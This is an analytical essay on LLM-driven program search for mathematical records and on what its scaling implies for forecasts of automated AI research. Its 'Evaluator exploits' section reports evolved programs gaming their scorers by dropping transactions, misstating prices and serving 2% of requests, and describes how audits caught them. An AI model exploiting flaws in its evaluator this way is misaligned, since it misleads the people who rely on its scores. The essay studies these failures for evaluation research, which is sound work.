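where H_n is the n-th Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family. Every function of this form is its own Fourier transform, so the search has to deal with only one function. The coefficients must also make f(0) equal zero. (Novikov and colleagues state that the function must be negative at zero, which Gideoni and colleagues identify as a mistake.) This leaves just three numbers to choose, and a competent optimiser can find the best values whatever harness surrounds it.

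Gideoni and colleagues added four more terms, up to H₂₈, so that the function could take more shapes. They also divided each polynomial Hₙ by 2ⁿ. This doesn't change which functions are possible, but it avoids the huge coefficients that make high-order terms numerically unstable. The leading coefficient of H₂₈, for example, drops from about 268 million to 1.

ShinkaEvolve and both baselines then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound by 0.0002, from 0.3523. The reformulation lowered it by another 0.0039, about 20 times as much. Since all three methods again got the same result, 0.3482 is probably the limit of the new formulation. Gideoni and colleagues think more terms would lower the bound further, but they ran into numerical instability again.

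Adding terms to a sum is mathematically simple, but a search that can submit only three coefficients can't do it. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that designing a good search space matters more than the search itself. They reformulated only one problem, though, so their experiment doesn't show how often reformulation would bring such a large gain. Letting a search change its own formulation also isn't always safe, because the fixed format and scoring rule stop programs from replacing the problem with an easier one.

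### Evaluator exploits

In *Evolution or Illusion?*, the evaluator for transaction scheduling checked that a schedule repeated no transaction, but not that it included them all. The best AdaEvolve program exploited this by scheduling one transaction from each of three workloads and leaving out the other 297. It finished in 46 units of time, compared with 227 for the best complete schedule. Its score was therefore 21,277, more than four times that of any other strategy's best program.

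The best OpenEvolve program's failure was harder to catch. The program completed two workloads but dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in the third. Its score of 4,973 was 13% above that of the best complete schedule, a margin that could easily pass for a real improvement.

Running more searches makes exploits more likely to appear. Two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs found the extreme exploit. The chance of including at least one of those two is 15% for three runs chosen at random from the 40, 44% for ten and 76% for twenty. An exploit that scores higher than any legitimate program can will stay on top no matter how many legitimate programs follow. Oved and colleagues cite *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) for the general point that taking the maximum over many runs is how one finds exploits.

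Evaluator errors matter more on hard tasks. Suppose a pass-or-fail evaluator accepts every correct program and one in 1,000 incorrect ones. If one candidate in ten is correct, 99% of the accepted programs are correct, but if only one in 10,000 is correct, that share falls to 9%. Drawing more samples produces more accepted programs without changing the share that are correct. Beyond some point, improving the evaluator therefore helps more than increasing the compute budget.

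Feedback can make the problem worse, because a program that scores high through an exploit becomes a parent of later candidates. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produces.

A few exploits can also distort averages. AdaEvolve's single runs averaged 4,766, the highest of the three strategies. If its two exploits each scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is below EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229.

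Oved and colleagues audited the best program from nearly all of their 600 runs with GPT-5-mini.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Servers that answer only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
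| Circle packing | No flaw found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | No flaw found | 0 of 120 |

The exploit was most common in PRISM, where it was also easiest to catch because the logs already recorded the share of requests served. For transaction scheduling, Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have beaten the best verified one, so each search run needed about six checks instead of 200. Re-running didn't expose the false Cloudcast prices, because the simulator took its prices from the submitted plan and gave the same wrong answer each time. Only comparing the plan's network with the real one could catch these programs.

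Beck and colleagues added checks on returned values and types to their mathematical tasks after they saw programs exploit the original evaluators.

### Lucky scores

Some evaluators give the same program a different score each time. A search that keeps the highest-scoring program will tend to choose programs whose scores were lucky.

Gideoni and colleagues studied this with agentic scaffolds, programs that make a series of model calls to answer a question. A simple one, majority vote, sends the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The researchers compared scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and ADAS, a system that designs agents automatically. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each search scored its scaffolds by having them answer the 2024 questions three times, and its best scaffold was then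 tested on the 2025 questions.

The scaffolds from all three automated methods lost more than 10% in accuracy between the two years, while the hand-written majority-vote scaffolds lost only about 5%. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain the shared loss. The automated methods' additional loss seems to come from selecting scaffolds that had scored well by luck.

A rough calculation suggests that a larger search would report higher scores even if none of its scaffolds were any better. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 answers to each question. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so with three answers per question the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. If the 50 scaffolds evaluated by independent sampling were all equally good,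 the highest score would be about 5 points too high by luck alone. With 500 scaffolds it would be nearly 7 points too high, and with 5,000 about 8.

When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, the scaffolds' accuracy on the 2024 questions fell, and the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared. They then required promising scaffolds to pass a second, larger test before being selected. Independent sampling then found a better scaffold, but that scaffold only tied with a majority vote over ten answers.

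This kind of noise affects transaction scheduling, where each evaluation uses randomly drawn workloads, so Oved and colleagues re-evaluated the best program from every run. It doesn't affect circle packing or the other exact mathematical problems.

### A false ceiling on kissing numbers

Several methods can also stop at the same result when it is far from the best possible. On the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both $20 baselines stopped at 438 spheres, and ShinkaEvolve did worse. When Gideoni and colleagues tried OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, it reached only 348 in 300 rounds. Running the baselines past $20, usually to $25 or $30 per problem, improved a result on three other problems but not on this one.

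Arrangements of more than 438 spheres exist, although this evidence alone would suggest otherwise. Mathematicians had already found one of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593.

AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and its prompts may have contained more expert knowledge, so the gap between 438 and 593 doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often write out the vectors directly and, at least at first, don't try to extend known constructions. In a long-known 11-dimensional lattice arrangement, each sphere also touches 438 others, so both baselines may have just reproduced it. AlphaEvolve's 593 is one more than the best result mathematicians already had.

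### Two records for sums and differences

The record for sums and differences of sets is better evidence that a plateau can be temporary, but published comparisons mix up two problems. Beck and colleagues list 1.21 as the best published result next to AlphaEvolve's 1.1584. The 1.1584 is an exponent for sets with many differences and few sums, while the 1.21 is a different exponent with nearly the opposite goal, many sums and few differences.

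On the problem with many differences, the record bound had stood at 1.14465 since 2007. The mathematicians behind it used a specific method to build a set of about 30,000 integers. AlphaEvolve instead ran what Tao describes as an unconstrained search and found a set of 54,265 integers that raised the bound to 1.1584.

That record lasted days. Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, returned to a modified version of the 2007 construction with much larger parameters, and got a set with more than 10^43,546 elements and a bound of 1.173050. No computer could list such a set, so an evaluator that builds sets element by element could not have scored it. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, raised the bound to 1.173077 by working out what happens as sets of this type grow without limit.

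| Date | Bound | Gain | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.1584 | 0.0138 | AlphaEvolve's search |
| May 2025 | 1.173050 | 0.0147 | Gerbicz's return to the 2007 recipe, with computer assistance |
| June 2025 | 1.173077 | 0.00003 | Zheng's analysis of the limit |
| May 2026 | 1.1740744 | 0.0010 | S. Griego; the collection doesn't give the method |

Search and human insight made gains of about the same size. AlphaEvolve also seems to have drawn attention to a neglected problem, since its record was the first improvement in 18 years and the next came within the month. Tao sees this as a good division of labour, in which systems like AlphaEvolve scan many problems for results that can be improved and experts then focus on those.

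The formulation also limits the gains here. According to *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, a page in the same collection, the formula AlphaEvolve's evaluator used cannot give a bound above 1.25, although the true exponent could be as high as 4/3.

The problem with many sums has a more dramatic history. For a finite set A of integers, the score is

C(A) = log(|A + A| / |A|) / log(|A − A| / |A|),

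where A + A is the set of all sums of two members and A − A is the set of all differences. A classical theorem says that C(A) can't exceed 2. Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, trace the record and report their own work with Hyra.

| Date | C(A) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.1259 | A family of sets by the mathematicians Penman and Wells |
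| November 2025 | 1.1219 | AlphaEvolve |
| April 2026 | 1.1440 | SimpleTES, the search system of Ye and colleagues, with gpt-oss-120b |
| April 2026 | 1.1449 | SimpleTES with training |
| July 2026 | About 1.21 | Hyra, searching explicit sets |
| July 2026 | 1.2851 | Codex with GPT-5.5 and human guidance |
| July 2026 | Approaches 2 | Hyra, proposing constructions in words |

AlphaEvolve's score of 1.1219 looked like a large gain because Georgiev and colleagues compared it with a 1973 set that scored 1.0598. They had missed the 2013 family, which was already slightly better than AlphaEvolve's result.

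Newer models didn't help much by themselves. Four agents using GPT-5.4 scored between 1.08 and 1.12, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1.1133, all below SimpleTES's score with the older gpt-oss-120b. Lin and Li don't give the budgets for these runs, so some of the agents may have searched less.

Hyra reached 1.21 by searching with the same kind of evaluator as SimpleTES. That evaluator needs a full list of each set's members, so memory and running time limit the size of the sets. Lin and Li removed this limit by changing how constructions were represented. Hyra's agents described them in ordinary language, with supporting arguments, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged them. After about 24 hours, Hyra had produced a family of sets whose scores approach 2, the highest value the classical theorem allows. Lin and Li then checked and corrected the argument and produced a computer-checked proof.

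The construction also shows why searching through lists couldn't have reached this result. One of its main ingredients is the set of base-12 digits {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 9}. Adding two of these digits can give any remainder on division by 12, while subtracting one from another can give every remainder except 6. For numbers made of j such digits, sums still reach every remainder on division by 12^j, but the share reached by differences falls from 92% with one digit to 68% with ten and 4% with a hundred. There are 60 million ten-digit numbers of this kind and more than 10^77 hundred-digit ones, so the advantage becomes large only in sets far too big to list. In Lin and Li's proof, the guaranteed score first passes 1.21 with a set of more than 10^190 elements.

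Explicit searches continued after this result. In September 2026, *EvoDuet* reported a program that tried variations on the 2013 family and refined the best of them by adding, removing and swapping elements. It found a set of 509 integers that raised the score from 1.144887, the result of SimpleTES with training, to 1.144999. Hyra had already reached 1.21 with explicit sets, and Lin and Li had proved that the true limit was 2, so the small gain did not mean that the problem was almost exhausted.

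## What does this imply for projections of many AI researchers working in parallel?

Some forecasts describe AI systems doing AI research themselves, with thousands or millions of copies running at once. These forecasts need an assumption about how much each extra copy adds, and most take it from economic models of research. In these models, the rate of progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers working in parallel and λ is usually between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A lower λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or waiting for earlier results.

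| λ | Speed with 10 times as many researchers | Speed with 1,000 times as many | Increase in researchers needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 16 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 63 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 251 times | 2.4 times |

### The values forecasters use

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses λ = 0.6. It models an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays the same. Progress depends on both research labour and compute for experiments. The model weights the two equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Having 30 times as many researchers then makes progress 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, times as fast.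 λ doesn't apply to thinking speed, so thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the rate of progress by a further 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15 times.

λ affects the total less here than the table might suggest. The total would be 11 with λ = 0.4 and 21 with λ = 0.8. Forethought also considered surveys of researchers and other estimates, and settled on a median speed-up of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

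There is little evidence for 0.6. Forethought writes in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about the value, and points to an earlier model of AI takeoff that used 0.7. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the paper was also posted, objected that the estimate had no justification and worried that readers would mistake the model's formality for evidence.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a λ of about 0.5 and applies it only to coding work. Its model combines the result with compute for experiments, then multiplies by "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Adding more copies of the same AI doesn't improve research taste.

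According to Forethought, the research group Epoch AI estimated that each doubling of the number of computer vision researchers historically came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. In a simple growth model, that figure is the ratio λ/β, where β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The same history therefore fits λ = 0.4 with β = 0.29 or λ = 0.8 with β = 0.57. Estimating λ and β separately would require data from a sudden jump in the number of researchers, like the one the forecasts consider, but past growth was steady.

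Even a well-measured λ might not hold for very large numbers of researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that under the usual formula enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

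Trammell's alternative adds a ceiling. Effective research effort equals the available effort or the amount that current "parallelization technology" can use, whichever is smaller. This technology includes anything that helps to divide work and recombine the results, such as Anthropic's software for teams of AI agents. What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

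- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual forecasts are unaffected.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for its timing incomplete.

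### How much faster is parallel search?

Program search allows some direct tests of how much parallel threads speed up discovery. If N parallel threads reach a result N^λ times as fast as one thread, they make N^(1−λ) times as many model calls in total. With λ = 0.6, for example, ten times as many threads would finish in a quarter of the time but make 2.5 times as many calls.

Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of threads in AlphaEvolve runs from 2 to 20. More threads brought earlier success but also more calls, which implies an exponent between 0 and 1. The threads shared their best constructions, so they weren't isolated searches. Georgiev and colleagues describe the results as noisy, and they averaged 100 runs with 2 threads but only 10 with 20. They recommend many threads for quick exploration and fewer threads over a longer period to save money.

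Beck and colleagues tested Hill Sampling, their greedy search, with 64 and with 512 edits per round, keeping the total number of edits the same. The 512-edit version had an eighth as many rounds, 25 instead of 200 on circle packing and 10 instead of 80 on Erdős minimum overlap. Having fewer rounds did no obvious harm. One of the 512-edit runs reached the top score on circle packing, and the 512-edit version was one of the two best methods on the Erdős problem.

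The broad version should also be much faster on the same hardware. Both versions used eight GPUs, but each GPU generated one response at a time in the narrow version and eight at a time in the broad one. If generating eight together takes only slightly longer than generating one, the broad version would finish in slightly more than an eighth of the time.

The broad version found the record circle packing after 14 rounds, which took 4 hours and 33 minutes, or about 20 minutes each. More GPUs would shorten each round, but never below the time needed to write and test the slowest candidate. If that took three minutes, 14 rounds would take at least 42 minutes with any number of GPUs.

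The $20 comparison by Gideoni and colleagues also suggests that a search can run in parallel with little loss in performance. Their two simple baselines spread easily across processor cores, so they took one to three hours per problem, against about ten for ShinkaEvolve. One of them, sequential sampling, did about as well as ShinkaEvolve. The comparison doesn't measure λ, though, because it compares different methods rather than one method with more workers.

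On these tasks, running tens or hundreds of candidates at once seems to work nearly as well as running the same number one after another. We can't infer much from these experiments about a million researchers working in parallel, and the candidates tested are far simpler than a research project.

### Why a curve of best scores doesn't give λ

The same search can give different exponents depending on whether we measure its best score or how fast it reaches a given score, so fitting a power of N to one of the best-score curves from earlier sections is not a reliable way to estimate λ. Suppose that a search samples independently and its scores are normally distributed. Raising the number of samples from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the expected best score from 3.2 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an exponent of less than 0.1. But ten times as many machines would reach any particular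 score in a tenth of the time on average, which gives an exponent of 1.

The second number is closer to what λ means in a growth model, because λ concerns the speed of progress. The first depends on the units of the score, so measuring the gap to the best possible score instead would give another exponent.

A best-score curve also mixes the effects of λ and β. Gains shrink during a search partly because the easy improvements come first, which would happen even if a single researcher did all the work. In circle packing, where the record is probably near the optimum, extra researchers would add almost nothing however well they worked together. The depth–breadth formula fitted by Xing and colleagues has the same limitation because it describes the remaining gap to a known record on one task.

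Trammell proposes an experiment that could separate the two effects. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. They would compare how much progress each group made in a fixed time and see at what size the agents began to duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how far such software can raise the ceiling.

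One could also measure how long each group takes to reach the same result. If one agent needs 40 hours and ten agents need 10 hours, λ is 0.6 over that range.

### Isolated samples and teams

The exponent also depends on whether the workers share what they find. The table shows how much this matters in the earlier toy task, where a program needs three ingredients in order. Workers who share start each round from the best program anyone has found. Isolated workers each build on their own best program until one of them finishes. Each exponent is calculated from its row and the one above.

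| Workers | Rounds needed, sharing | Exponent | Rounds needed, isolated | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | – | 300 | – |
| 10 | 31 | 1.0 | 97 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 38 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.4 |

Ten workers who share are almost ten times as fast as one, while ten isolated workers are only three times as fast. Beyond 100 workers, though, sharing brings little further gain, which is a small version of Trammell's ceiling. Even in such a simple task, the exponent ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, a wider range than forecasters use.

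The toy task has no dead ends, so it leaves out the main risk of sharing, which is that the whole team can get stuck if everyone adopts the same promising but mediocre program. CodeEvolve, for example, did better when islands exchanged programs only with their neighbours. But Beck and colleagues found that letting 64 groups work separately for four steps before merging them did worse on the Erdős problem than sharing after every round. The best amount of sharing probably depends on how often searches on the task run into dead ends.

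A team of agents can also share more than its best program. Agents can divide up a problem and report failures so that others don't repeat them. Trammell expects AI agents to be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing people with AI could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

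The drawback is that identical copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and a Bohr. This happened more literally in the quantum-code program search experiment, where almost all the independent samples written under one piece of advice behaved identically. Trammell thinks that AI teams are much less diverse than human ones today, but that training copies differently should eventually make them more diverse.

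### Reasons to expect continued returns

The ceiling on any one problem matters less if there are many problems. Copies working on separate problems don't duplicate each other's work, so ten times as many searches could produce ten times as many results until the good problems run out. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective when they applied it to a large portfolio of loosely related problems, with little expert supervision of each. OpenAI's October 2026 release suggests that there are many good problems to work on. But working on separate problems in parallel doesn't necessarily speed up a single line of research, and people will probably choose the most valuable problems first.

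Generating many candidates is useful when checking each one takes little compute, because a search can discard thousands of bad candidates for each good one. AI tools can now do some of the later checking too. On a finite-field version of the Kakeya problem, which asks for small sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, proved that it worked and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof, another Google system, then formalized the proof so that a computer could check it. People connected the three tools, but the example shows that AI can automate more than the search for a high score. Results can also lead to new research, as when AlphaEvolve's constructions for two problems inspired separate papers by Tao.

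Some discoveries make AI development itself faster, and this matters most for forecasts. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve how Google's chips divide up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini. The affected kernels ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

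These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small as a feedback loop. It would take 69 successive 1% cuts to halve the training time. Forethought estimates that training efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, and at that rate a 1% gain takes less than three days. The figures also imply that the improved kernels took up only about 5% of training time, so making them instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

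The engineering time saved may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from months to days. The 1% figure is also an early result from one project in 2025, and newer models can take on much more of the research process.

### Reasons for doubt

Much AI research depends on slow and expensive experiments. Trammell notes that some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips. If an experiment takes a week, only 52 successive rounds fit in a year, however many researchers there are.

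Fifty-two rounds could still achieve a lot if each tested enough programs, since Hill Sampling found its record packing in only 14. But Hill Sampling tested 512 programs per round, and no company could afford 512 full-scale training runs a week. Cost stopped ShinkaEvolve's search for a training objective after 30 rounds, even though each candidate only required training a fairly small model.

How much this matters depends on how well researchers can manage with small experiments. Forethought cites interviews for *AI 2027* in which AI researchers estimated that having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%. If they are right, compute is a serious constraint but far from an absolute one. But the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced, and their estimates concern people rather than vast numbers of AI copies sharing the same chips.

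Many research goals also have no evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does best when it can climb a smooth score, and sometimes struggles otherwise. An evaluator can measure whether a kernel is faster, but it is much harder to score how promising a research direction is or how safe a model is. Without a reliable score, extra copies produce more proposals that someone still has to judge. The results on evaluator exploits suggest that a poor score could make things worse as the search grows.

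People also do much of the work of making a problem searchable. Gideoni and colleagues point out that domain experts, not the search systems, designed the better formulation of the uncertainty inequality. At four hours of preparation per problem, setting up 1,000 problems would take one person about two years. This limit may not last, because models are getting better at formulating problems themselves. Studies that begin with a finished evaluator can't measure how quickly models are improving at this.

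### Where forecasters stood in November 2026

The most aggressive forecast considered here comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project, and relies on evidence from inside an AI company rather than program-search curves. They start from an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI has sped up progress by about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

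They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team working without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

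The 1.7 figure is more relevant to AI research than any circle-packing score, but it doesn't determine λ. With λ = 0.5, tripling the number of researchers would produce about the same speed-up, but the same number of researchers could also achieve it by working faster or choosing better experiments. The estimate also covers a period when people still directed much of the work, so it can't show how returns would change with vastly more AI copies.

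Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. According to Forethought, Erdil and a co-author argued in 2025 that a software-driven explosion was unlikely to improve algorithms more than tenfold, while Forethought expected several tenfold improvements. Patel writes that Erdil and Kokotajlo still agreed on more than expected, including that either probability is high enough to require serious planning.

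In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to improve rapidly. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that the pace of adaptation will largely determine how fast AI changes society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They see AI advancing further on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Program search fits that pattern, but its tasks are a biased sample because researchers apply it only where they can write an evaluator.
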